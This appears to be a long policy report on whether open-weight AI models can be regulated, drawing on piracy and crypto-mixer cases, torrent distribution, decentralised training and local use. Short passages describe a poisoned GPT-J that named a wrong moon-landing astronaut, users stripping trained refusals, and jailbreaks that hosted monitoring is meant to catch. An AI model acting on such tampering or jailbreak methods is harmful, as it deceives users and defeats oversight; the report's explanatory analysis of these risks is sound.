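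Closing a central site had a larger effect, though not always a lasting one. German police shut down kino.to, the country's leading pirate streaming site, in June 2011. The economists Luis Aguiar, Jörg Claussen and Christian Peukert studied users' browsing records and found that the site's users cut their pirate viewing by about 30 percent over the next four weeks. Their use of licensed film sites rose by only 2.5 percent. New pirate sites soon appeared and the audience spread across many of them, which would have made the next raid less effective.

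The closure of Megaupload, a file-hosting site, in January 2012 helped sellers more. Brett Danaher and Michael Smith compared twelve countries where the site's popularity had varied, and estimated that the closure raised film studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 percent. With Rahul Telang, they later studied court-ordered blocks in Britain. Blocking the Pirate Bay alone in 2012 mostly sent people to other pirate sites. When internet providers blocked 53 sites at once in November 2014, total piracy among the affected users fell by 22 percent and their visits to paid streaming services rose by 6 percent.

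Sweden targeted the users themselves. From April 2009, a new law made it easier for copyright owners to identify the people behind internet addresses. Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang compared Sweden with Norway and Finland and found that internet traffic fell by 16 percent and music sales rose by 36 percent in the first six months. The effect then almost disappeared, probably because few prosecutions followed.

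These results probably overstate what similar measures would achieve against AI models. People who watch pirated films keep wanting new ones, so they have to find another site each time one closes. A good model can be used for years once downloaded, so closing a site would mainly affect people who don't yet have the model or who want a newer one.

### Mixers, and a duty to know customers

Cryptocurrency is the closer precedent for know-your-customer duties. An American business that transmits money must register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), identify its customers and report suspicious transactions. Most cryptocurrency payments appear on a public ledger, but a mixer defeats the purpose of those checks by pooling many people's coins so that an observer cannot tell which deposit funded which withdrawal.

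Under FinCEN guidance from May 2019, someone who accepts cryptocurrency and passes it on in a way that hides its source is a money transmitter and has all the duties of one. Someone who only supplies the anonymising software is "engaged in trade", like a seller of any other tool, and has none of those duties. Bitcoin Fog was clearly a money transmitter because it took in its customers' coins and paid them out again. Its operator, Roman Sterlingov, went to prison, and Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeal court has upheld the conviction.

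Tornado Cash is much harder to classify. It consists largely of smart contracts, programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them an instruction. A user pays a fixed sum into a pool, receives a secret code, and later uses the code to withdraw the same sum to a new address. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to alter the main pools. After that, nobody, including the developers, could block a user from those pools.

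The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, alleging that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered billions of dollars through it. The project's website went offline, but the pools kept working. The analytics firm Chainalysis found that deposits fell 68 percent in the 30 days after the sanctions. Most law-abiding users presumably stayed away because they feared the legal consequences.

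Six users challenged the sanctions and won. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, decided in November 2024, the Fifth Circuit considered a statute that lets the government block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The judges reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that owners can keep other people out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the unalterable pools, so they were not property. The judges recognised that the 1977 statute fitted this technology badly, but thought changing it was up to Congress. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026).

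*Van Loon* protected Tornado Cash's code but did not shield its developers from prosecution. Federal prosecutors in New York had charged one of them, Roman Storm, with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. They focused on what Storm and his colleagues had kept running alongside the pools, such as the website through which most people used them. They also pointed to the developers' digital tokens, which stood to gain value as Tornado Cash grew. According to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*, the sanctions charge alleges that Storm kept operating Tornado Cash after the Treasury sanctioned it.

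In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm on the money transmitting charge and could not agree on the other two. Prosecutors had dropped their argument that he should have registered with FinCEN and relied instead on a part of the statute that makes it a crime to transmit money one knows to come from crime. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that a mixer's author must identify its users.

Even that conviction may not stand, because Storm has asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him, arguing that the evidence was legally insufficient. The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid* reports that at the hearing on that motion, the defence stressed that the software never took custody of users' money, while the prosecution stressed Storm's profits. The judge had not ruled by late August 2026, when she moved the retrial on the two undecided charges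 to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Storm faces up to five years in prison for the existing conviction.

The government's position has also shifted. Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, said the department would not approve new charges of this kind where software is truly decentralised and no third party controls users' assets. Crypto Valley Journal reports that members of both parties introduced a bill in February 2026 to protect software developers from prosecution.

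A Dutch court was harsher on Storm's colleague Alexey Pertsev, sentencing him in May 2024 to five years and four months for money laundering. He appealed. Pertsev had argued that he could not control what others did with the pools, but the judges replied that he and his colleagues had chosen to build them that way. On that reasoning, giving up control is part of the offence, whereas in *Van Loon* the government lost because the developers had given up control.

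The prosecution of Samourai Wallet's developers, Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, ended without a ruling on whether their app made them money transmitters. The app left users in sole possession of their coins, and in 2023 FinCEN staff told prosecutors informally that this suggested the business was not a money transmitter. But the developers ran a server that coordinated the mixing, and they earned more than $6 million in fees. Rodriguez had described mixing in a private message as "money laundering for bitcoin", and Hill had promoted the app on a darknet forum. They pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conspiring to transmit criminal proceeds. Rodriguez was sentenced to five years in prison and Hill to four. Their pleas don't bind other developers, who can still argue that they are not money transmitters if only users hold the coins.

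### What decided the cases

| Defendant | What it still ran | Income from use | Encouraged wrongdoing? | Knew of it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napster | Central index | Future revenue tied to user numbers | Not decisive | Yes | Lost |
| Grokster | Little that users depended on | Advertising | Yes | Yes | Lost |
| Kaneko (Winny) | No central server | None | No, he warned against it | In general terms | Acquitted |
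| Cox | Subscribers' connections | Flat monthly fee | No | Yes, by internet address | Won |
| Storm (Tornado Cash) | Website and related tools | Tokens | Disputed | Yes, according to prosecutors | Convicted on one count, ruling pending |
| Samourai Wallet | Mixing server | Fees | Yes | Yes | Guilty pleas |

Encouraging unlawful use creates the greatest legal risk for someone who runs no service. Grokster lost because it did this, although its design otherwise gave it a good defence. Continuing control is also risky because a court can order the person to use it and a prosecutor can describe it as running a business, but control alone did not make Cox liable.

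In American copyright law, a supplier can know that many of its customers infringe without being liable, but under the money transmitting statute, knowledge that the funds come from crime is part of the offence. Income usually serves as supporting evidence of motive, and none of these defendants lost merely for making money, although vicarious liability does require a financial interest.

### A lab, a volunteer and a programmer

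American courts do not yet appear to have applied these decisions to people who distribute or run open-weight models, so the analysis below is inferred from the cases and is not settled law. Suppose a swindler uses an open-weight model at home to write messages that trick pensioners out of their savings. A lab trained the model and published the weights, a volunteer named Ana helped distribute them over BitTorrent, and a programmer named Tom wrote the free program that the swindler used to run them.

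**The lab** would probably defeat a claim that it aided the fraud. It knows that some people will misuse its model, just as Sony knew that some people would misuse a Betamax, but the model has many lawful uses and the lab has no dealings with the swindler. The Supreme Court has taken a similar approach outside copyright. In 2023 it held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by carrying the responsible group's posts, and in 2025 it rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to traffickers.

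The result could change if the lab advertised the model to people whom other companies had turned away for attempting fraud. It could also change if the lab released an add-on trained only to write scam messages, because the NVIDIA ruling suggests that a court might judge the add-on separately from the model. A lab that also offers the model through its own website is an ordinary provider for people who use it there. Negligence and product liability are separate risks, since neither requires intent to help a wrongdoer.

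**Ana's position** depends mainly on the file. She is a seeder, meaning she keeps a complete copy on her computer and uploads pieces to anyone who asks. If the licence allows redistribution, this infringes nobody's copyright. Her connection to the fraud is also remote, because she sent pieces of a lawful, general-purpose file to strangers and knew nothing of their plans.

If somebody stole the weights, or the licence forbids sharing them, Ana may be infringing copyright directly. She could not then rely on *Cox*, which protects people who supply a service to infringers. She could still argue that copyright does not cover weights, because an automated process set the numbers, a point American courts have not settled. A copyright owner could collect her internet address from the network, as the film company did with Meta's. But under a Ninth Circuit precedent that the judge in that case applied,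 being the registered subscriber at an address is not enough to show that someone is the infringer. The owner would need further evidence that it was Ana and not, for example, her flatmate.

**Tom** probably has the best defence of the three, provided that his program runs any compatible model. He resembles the software supplier in FinCEN's guidance. He holds nothing belonging to the user, sees none of the prompts, and earns nothing when someone uses the program.

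The developer could weaken that defence by adding features. A searchable catalogue kept on his own server would be similar to Napster's index, and a copyright owner could notify him of a stolen model and ask him to remove it. If he adds a paid option that sends difficult questions to a larger model on rented machines, he becomes an operator for those questions and may have to check ages or monitor conversations. A button that fetches a model built solely to make sexual images of children would weaken his defence much more than either feature, and the program's other uses would be unlikely to protect him from liability.

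A court that found Tom liable could order him to pay damages, take down the catalogue or stop distributing the program. It could not make him identify the swindler, because he never had a list of users. Storm is in the same position with the Tornado Cash pools, which will keep accepting deposits without requiring a name whether or not he goes to prison.

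## How weights spread without a host, and what still needs a developer

Ana, the volunteer in the last example, can give a model to thousands of strangers without a hosting company because BitTorrent divides the host's work among the people who want the file. But somebody had to train that model first, and its replacement will also need a developer to train it.

### How a weight file travels

Suppose Ana wants to share Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model whose files total 1.56 terabytes. Her BitTorrent program cuts the files into about 93,000 pieces of, say, 16 megabytes each. It puts each piece through a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a short fingerprint. If even one bit of a piece changes, its fingerprint is completely different. The program then writes the fingerprints, file names and file sizes into a torrent file of about two megabytes.

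Next, the program hashes that entire description. The result, called the info hash, is 40 characters long and identifies this exact set of files. A magnet link is a line of text containing the info hash, and Ana can paste it into a forum post or text message.

When Ben opens the link, his program has to find people who hold the files. Older torrents needed a tracker, which is a server that lists everyone taking part. Many now use a distributed hash table instead, which is a directory spread across the participants' own computers. AnimMouse's *torrent-webseed-creator* describes a tool that makes trackerless torrents. Ben's program looks up the info hash, receives some internet addresses, and fetches the torrent file from one of them. Then it asks several people at once for pieces, usually starting with the rarest, and discards any piece that doesn't match its fingerprint. Ben can upload his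 first good piece while he waits for the rest. Once he has them all, he is a seeder like Ana, and she can switch off her computer.

On a connection of 100 megabits per second, one copy of Kimi K3 takes about 35 hours to download. The advantage of sharing shows when many people want it. Let *F* be the size of the file, *N* the number of downloaders, *s* Ana's upload speed and *u* the upload speed of each downloader. At best, the time until everyone has a copy is:

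*without sharing: N × F ÷ s*

*with sharing: N × F ÷ (s + N × u)*

If Ana uploads at 100 megabits per second and 50 downloaders upload at 20 each, Ana alone would need 72 days to send everyone the file, but the group can finish in under a week. With 500 downloaders, Ana alone would need almost two years, but the group would need just over seven days because each new downloader adds upload capacity.

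BitTorrent still needs the helpers that Wu found behind most peer-to-peer networks, including somebody to tell Ben which 40 characters identify Kimi K3. But a list of magnet links is so small that anyone can copy it in seconds and post it elsewhere.

Torrents have two further weaknesses that matter to a court or regulator. Participants can see one another's internet addresses, so a torrent gives its users much less privacy than Briar does. A torrent also lasts only as long as people keep seeding it. If the last person with a particular piece leaves, nobody else can complete the file.

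### What a matching hash proves

According to an Iowa State University design document for a system that shares code repositories by torrent, any recipient can verify that every byte matches the original. The same check protects people who download model weights. If a stranger sends Ben an altered piece of Kimi K3, the piece will fail the check, so Ben doesn't have to trust any of the people he downloads from.

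Ben does have to trust whoever made the torrent. The fingerprints prove that his copy matches the files that person started with, but not that those files came from Kimi K3's developer or that they are safe. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited an open model, GPT-J, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon and otherwise answered normally. The company uploaded the edited model under a name one letter different from that of the real developer, EleutherAI. A torrent of the edited model would have passed every hash check.

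Some file formats are dangerous because they can carry code that runs when the user opens the file. In a 2026 thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *White house just restrict the access to Chatgpt 5.6*, one participant advises torrent users to download models only in the safetensors format, which holds the weights and no executable code. The same participant wants someone to archive the major model pages on Hugging Face so that people can check a torrent's hashes against those the developer published.

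That advice gives the developer a role again. A hash helps Ben establish where a file came from only if he gets the correct hash from a source he trusts, and the obvious source is the organisation that trained the model. Even an untampered file may behave badly, because the developer could have trained a hidden flaw into it or done poor safety work, and checking the hash can't detect either problem.

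Hashes also help anyone trying to remove a model, because a host can use them to recognise exact copies and refuse to store them. But many users want a compressed version that fits on their own machine, and compressing the weights changes the hashes. A list of forbidden hashes would have to grow with each new version.

### From a leak to a way of publishing

Meta announced its LLaMA models in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* explains that the company had limited access to prevent misuse. Within a week, a user called "llamanon" had posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan's technology board. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks*, somebody then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, next to the application form, saying it would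 save bandwidth.

Later that March Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against a repository containing a script that downloaded the leaked weights, and GitHub took the repository down. This removed one convenient route to the weights but did not affect the torrent, because GitHub had never held the pieces. ITPro's *Calls for AI models to be stored on Bitcoin gain traction* describes a developer who sought to make removal harder still by urging others to spread LLaMA, and a model derived from it called Alpaca, by torrent and then record them on the Bitcoin blockchain. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to ask Meta how it had assessed the risks before releasing the model.

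Meta does not seem to have tried very hard to stop the leaked weights from spreading. It could have sued people who shared the file, as record companies had done over songs, but there is no public sign that it did. In July 2023 it released LLaMA's successor to nearly anyone who accepted the licence, so it soon had little reason to chase copies of the older model. The torrent's survival is often cited as proof that a state or company cannot recall weights, but it may be weaker evidence than that.

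The more lasting result was llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023 to run LLaMA on an ordinary computer's processor. It worked with 4-bit weights, a compressed form that let a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) fit in ordinary memory. Many popular programs for running models at home now depend on it.

Developers soon began to use torrents themselves. In September 2023 the French company Mistral AI released its first model, Mistral 7B, by posting a magnet link on Twitter. It did the same that December with the larger Mixtral 8x7B, days before publishing any explanation of the model. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-1 by torrent in March 2024. The method was cheap and attracted much attention.

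All of these companies were publicly identifiable. Mistral had an office in Paris, signed its releases and also put the models on Hugging Face, so authorities that wanted to impose a duty on it knew how to contact it. When a model is distributed by torrent, no host can withdraw the file, but a developer that wants credit for its work still has to identify itself, which allows authorities to find it.

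### Kimi K3 and the torrent indexes

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for the largest open-weight model from its Chinese rival DeepSeek. Its Hugging Face listing has 118 files, and most of the large ones are about 17 gigabytes each.

The Kimi K3 licence sets conditions that will never apply to a small user. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a clause on "Model as a Service" businesses, which run the model for others. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. Moonshot calls the model "open weight" rather than "open source", a term that usually implies no such restrictions.

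Moonshot had a practical reason to aim the clause at large hosting companies, which, like Kraakman's gatekeepers, are few, visible and able to pay. It could never negotiate with everyone who downloads a file. Most people will also use Kimi K3 through hosting companies, because the model needs far more memory than a home computer has. Willison found that on the day of release, customers of the marketplace OpenRouter could already choose among seven companies running it, most at Moonshot's price. Because of the memory requirement, a torrent of the model is useful mainly to organisations with serious hardware, which are easier to identify than a person with a laptop.

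Interest in torrents grew during 2026 for political and commercial reasons. The Nvidia forum thread began after the US government restricted access to leading closed models, and the person who started it asked whether it was time to build a "Piratebay for models". Another participant feared that Hugging Face might have to check its users' identities. Others worried more about companies than governments, and one reported that Microsoft had taken down models of its own that people relied on. Several thought the discussion was silly. The thread shows that some users were already making backups, but it can't show how widespread these views are.

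Index sites such as llama.garden and Hugging Bay now list torrents of open models. According to *Torrenting emerges as a legal, decentralized alternative for downloading AI models*, from the aggregator Daily News, llama.garden takes models from Hugging Face and reportedly uses it as a "web seed", an ordinary web server from which a BitTorrent program can fetch pieces of a file as if from another participant. A companion item, *Llama.garden Introduces BitTorrent and Web Seeds for Decentralized LLM Distribution*, adds that each torrent corresponds to a specific version of the files on Hugging Face.

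A web seed lets the first person download a model before any peer has a copy, but it also means that the torrent initially depends on a host. If Hugging Face removed the model, the web seed would stop working, and the torrent would survive only if enough people had already completed their copies and chose to keep seeding. They probably would for a famous model, but an obscure one with few downloads might well become unavailable.

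Other tools have the same dependence. The PyPI page for *HF-Torrent* describes a program that downloads a model from Hugging Face and then turns it into a torrent. HuggingSocial also keeps the list of models, the comments and the votes on a peer-to-peer network, so there is no company behind the index to sue. Its files come by torrent or from ordinary web mirrors.

### How much of the traffic is peer to peer

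Nobody appears to have published the share of model downloads that travel peer to peer. The best data come from Hugging Face, which *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes as the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models. The paper analyses the site's complete weekly download records from June 2020 to August 2025, which cover 2.2 billion downloads. These records count a person at most once per model per day and leave out any copy that passes from one user to another.

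Some of that uncounted sharing is large but of little legal interest. *The problem* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports much of the software behind cloud computing, gives the example of a company with 200 machines that each need a 130-gigabyte model. If every machine downloads its own copy, Hugging Face sends 26 terabytes. With Dragonfly, one machine fetches the model and the others pass pieces among themselves, so Hugging Face sends only 130 gigabytes. This is technically peer-to-peer distribution, but the model still comes from a host, and one company controls all 200 machines.

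Outside company networks, peer-to-peer transfer probably accounts for a small share of model downloads. The torrent tools mostly begin with a Hugging Face download, and a user who can download from Hugging Face directly has little reason to use a torrent instead. Habit and software design also favour the site. noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* notes that the library programmers use to fetch models has the site's address as its default. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reports that the site has more than 18 million users and 3 million models.

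Hugging Face's influence also extends to the programs that run the files. Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, studied 7,681 accepted changes to llama.cpp, the program that grew out of the LLaMA leak. Individuals with no identified company contributed about 65 percent of the changes in the project's earliest months but only about 30 percent by 2026. Chip makers, model developers and the project's core team made most of the rest. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging Face. The study compares the company's position to an "obligatory passage point", a place everyone has to go through, because Hugging Face now helps store the models, convert them and load them into the program.

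Hugging Face is not strictly "obligatory". The code of llama.cpp is public, so other programmers could continue it without the company, and the program will run a file from any source, including a torrent. But someone has to keep updating the code, because a model with a new design often won't run until a programmer adds support for it. Companies now pay for much of that work.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to run AI models, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised to keep the site open to every model builder and not to require Nvidia's chips. The US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). The companies still aim to complete the deal in the first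 half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026). The sale would put the main host on which a government could impose duties inside a very large American company with a great deal to lose.

Torrents could replace Hugging Face for much of what people download, because demand is concentrated in a small share of models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that 2,875 of the site's 1.88 million models accounted for 49.6 percent of all downloads. Volunteers could keep a few thousand models available without much trouble, but not the rest, many of which would soon lose their last seeder.

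A user who lost access to Hugging Face might turn to a foreign host instead of torrents. ModelScope, which belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba, offers ordinary downloads of thousands of models, including large Chinese ones. A foreign host is simpler to use than a torrent and may be just as hard for an American or European regulator to reach, although the law would still bind its operator.

### One user is enough

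Moving to a new messenger is slow because people need their contacts to move too, and this is hardest for an app with few users. If a share *p* of people have installed the app, each independently of the others, the chance that any two people can talk on it is *p* × *p*. With one person in twenty using the app, that is one pair in 400. Friends don't choose independently, so a close group can move to Briar together, but someone still has to persuade the others. Economists call this a network effect. Each new user makes the product more valuable to the rest, and below a certain number of users it may never catch on.

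A cryptocurrency mixer has the same weakness. When US sanctions drove most deposits away from Tornado Cash, the remaining users had fewer others to hide among.

An open-weight model works just as well if nobody else in the country has a copy, so partial enforcement achieves less against models than against serverless messengers. A law that persuaded 95 percent of people to stop using a serverless messenger would severely damage the network for the other 5 percent, whereas people who still downloaded a model would lose nothing if the other 95 percent stopped. When the danger comes from a few determined people, such as swindlers, they are also the people the law is least likely to deter.

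People who run models locally do benefit from other users, though less directly. Downloading by torrent requires seeders, and beginners need instructions, compressed versions of the model and someone to ask when it doesn't start. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) examined discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run models themselves. Members valued privacy, reliability, the freedom to experiment and the ability to avoid what they saw as censorship. They were put off by a steep learning curve, scattered software and the better performance of closed systems.

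Most local use relies on a community, which a hostile law could shrink. This would mostly hurt newcomers, because somebody who already has a working model can keep using it without the forum. A Briar user would still need her friends on the network, since she uses it to write to them.

### Old weights fall behind

A downloaded model will write a cover letter as well in 2030 as it does today, but its knowledge stops at the date of its training, and better models keep coming out. The forum study cites earlier research that describes users of open models as nomads, who leave each model when a newer one outperforms it. A model that nobody updates therefore becomes a worse substitute for a hosted service each year. In Wu's calculation, this increases the disadvantage of avoiding the law.

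How quickly it rises depends on whether new open models keep appearing. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average lag at about three months. Fortune (2026) wrote in August that open developers were "increasingly closing the gap" with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

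Moonshot published its own comparison with closed models as they stood in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, the page that carries these results, includes the following scores, where higher is better:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, tasks on a computer's command line | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
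| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions, with tools | 56.0 | 63.0 | 58.0 |
| CritPt, research problems in physics | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |

Kimi K3 roughly ties on one of these tests and trails on the others, most clearly in physics. Moonshot chose the tests and ran many of them itself, which may favor its model. Developers of closed models have also released newer ones since. Still, a gap this size would matter little to someone who wants help with ordinary work.

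The scores may overstate the gap for users whom a provider would refuse. One of Moonshot's in-house coding tests includes cybersecurity tasks. Out of 80 tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused one and 13 triggered a fallback, while OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards stopped GPT-5.6 Sol on ten. Claude still beat Kimi K3 overall, 76.9 to 72.9, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.8.

For some purposes an old model is good enough indefinitely. In August 2024 the start-up Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from October 2022, from its Hugging Face page, and other users put copies back on the site. When *Economies of Open Intelligence* ranked the models uploaded over the following year, one copy came second with 2.4 percent of downloads and another fifth with 1.1 percent. Together they were downloaded more than DeepSeek-R1, the most popular new model of the period, even though newer image generators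 were available.

The ageing of models therefore helps the law more with some users than with others. A business that wants the best coding assistant will return to hosted services or wait for the next open release. A person who wants a companion without age checks can be content with the same file for years. A scammer can also keep using an old model, because pensioners don't become harder to fool when better models are released.

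### Can training lose its addressee too?

An identifiable organisation usually develops a large model, mainly because training is expensive. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text) that the model learns from. Meta trained Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. Meta used up to 16,000 high-end chips.

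Several groups are trying to train models on machines in different places instead of in a data centre. Chips in a data centre constantly exchange results over very fast cables. If machines connected by the internet exchanged results that often, they would spend most of their time waiting for data. Newer methods therefore let each group of machines train separately for many steps before sending the others a heavily compressed summary of its changes to the model.

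Prime Intellect, an American company, used such a method in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines across three continents. In May 2025 it released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Contributors' machines did only the last stage of INTELLECT-2's training, starting from a finished model that Alibaba's Qwen team had released. The same month, another American company, Nous Research, began training a model with 40 billion parameters, with a target of 20 trillion tokens.

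The largest run completed so far appears to be Covenant-72B, published in March 2026. Its organisers worked through Templar, a project on the Bittensor blockchain that pays contributors in digital tokens, and let participants join or leave without asking permission. Here is how the completed runs that started from nothing compare with Meta's model:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Calculations | Organiser |
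|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Prime Intellect |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | Covenant AI, through Templar |
| Llama 3.1 (2024), in Meta's data centres | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 4 × 10²⁵ | Meta |

Training Covenant-72B took about one-eightieth of the computing that Meta had used to train a model nearly two years older. Covenant-72B scored about the same on tests as Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, so anyone who had to rely on decentralised training alone would be almost three years behind.

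The gap could shrink. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs were about a thousand times smaller than the largest runs at the leading laboratories, but were growing about twenty-fold a year, against five-fold for the leaders. At those rates the gap would shrink four-fold each year and close in about five years. But the trend started from very small projects and may not last that long, and contributors would have to find ever more money and electricity to sustain it. The comparison is also uncertain because outsiders can only guess how much computing a closed model took.

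Training spread across many machines in many places still needs an organiser to decide what model to train, even if anyone may join the run. Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Covenant AI are companies with publicly named founders. In each case the organisers chose the model's design and the training text, wrote the software and published the result under their own name. They would be easy to identify under a law that binds whoever develops and releases a model.

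An organiser could go further and copy Tornado Cash's developers by starting a training run under rules that nobody can change and then giving up control. This would be risky, because training runs go wrong and need people to step in, and because the Dutch court treated the choice to build something uncontrollable as part of the offence. The contributors might also be easy to trace, since a run such as Covenant-72B needs groups of expensive data-centre chips, which people often rent from cloud companies that know who is paying.

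Changing an existing model, by contrast, costs little. A person with one good graphics card can take published weights, train them further on a small set of examples and upload the result under a made-up name. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that, among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those uploaded by users with no known affiliation accounted for 33.8 percent of downloads, about twice the share of either Chinese or American organisations. Many of these users only compress a model or adjust its style. But if one of them has trained a model to encourage self-harm, tracing the file to its origin will lead to the company that released the original weights, such as Alibaba or Meta, and not to the person who made the change.

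## Identifying customers and monitoring use when the model runs locally

Once a model runs on the user's own computer, no company can connect a harmful request to an account or a name. Whether anyone can still identify the user depends largely on the model's size, because most people would have to rent the hardware that the largest models need.

### What a hosted provider can do

Suppose the swindler who targets pensioners uses a hosted chatbot instead of running a model at home. He opens an account, and the company checks his email address, phone number or payment card. It stores his prompts and the model's answers. Its software searches those records for signs of fraud and sends suspicious ones to an employee, who can suspend the account. The company can then report him to the police and hand over his messages.

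These steps depend on one another. The company can't flag a prompt it never received, and suspending an account achieves little without a good identity check, since the swindler can open another with a new email address.

| Step | Hosted model | Model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the account | The company decides what proof to ask for | Vanishes, because there is no account |
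| Log prompts | The company keeps a copy | Any log stays on the user's disk |
| Flag misuse | Software and staff search the logs | Vanishes, unless the user leaves a filter switched on |
| Suspend | The company closes the account | Vanishes |
| Report | The company tells the authorities what it saw | Vanishes, because no company saw anything |

Monitoring is very important to hosted providers because their other safeguards are imperfect. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) concedes that probably no company can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are methods of getting round its safeguards. For its Fable 5 model, the company tries to make jailbreaks either narrow in effect or difficult to find, and relies on monitoring to catch the ones that work. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to do this, though it says the policy's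 unpopularity has had "real costs". Users of an open-weight model can also remove the refusals that its developer trained into it, as Casper and colleagues explain.

The police can still investigate someone who runs a model at home. Many programs save conversations on the disk, and officers with a warrant can search a computer. Someone who uses a local model to swindle pensioners also needs a phone number or email account to reach them, and a bank account to receive their money. His bank has to know who he is, whether or not he used AI. But no AI provider is monitoring his use of the model, so the police lose the chance of a warning before he sends the first message.

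The loss is greater when the harm leaves no evidence outside the conversation. If a fifteen-year-old tells a companion model running on her laptop that she wants to die, there is no payment or message for anyone else to notice.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release. For open weights, the code therefore emphasises safeguards before release and clear warnings to people who build on the model.

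### The directive of 12 June 2026

The US Commerce Department issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The company replied that the method was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

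Anthropic then had to work out which of its customers were foreign. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the company could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. A phone number or payment card doesn't show citizenship, and Anthropic may have no data that distinguishes a French engineer in Boston from her American colleague. Anthropic in effect treated all its customers as foreigners, much as a Californian chatbot operator may treat every user as a minor.

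The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The next day, Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that the company had restored Fable 5 worldwide. The episode may still lead to more identity checks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

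It is uncertain whether chatting with a hosted model counts as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the earlier position of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Under that position, a company did not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, provided they could not download it or receive its code.

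Whatever its legal basis, the order worked within hours, because Anthropic's customers had never had copies of the weights. OpenAI could not have fully obeyed a similar order about gpt-oss-120b, because people already have their own copies.

Lawful users also lose access when Anthropic switches off a model. The company objected that the government was recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people because of one narrow jailbreak. The shutdown gave businesses that lost access without notice a good reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve.

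### Which models fit on a home computer

The memory needed to hold a model's weights follows from a short formula:

*bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8*

The division by eight is there because a byte contains eight bits. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each, and compressing them to 4 bits cuts the memory to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality. Willison (2026) ran Qwen 3.8, a model with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop. Here is how it compares with two larger models:

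| Model | Parameters | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 16 | 54 gigabytes |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, compressed | 27 billion | 4 | 13.5 gigabytes |
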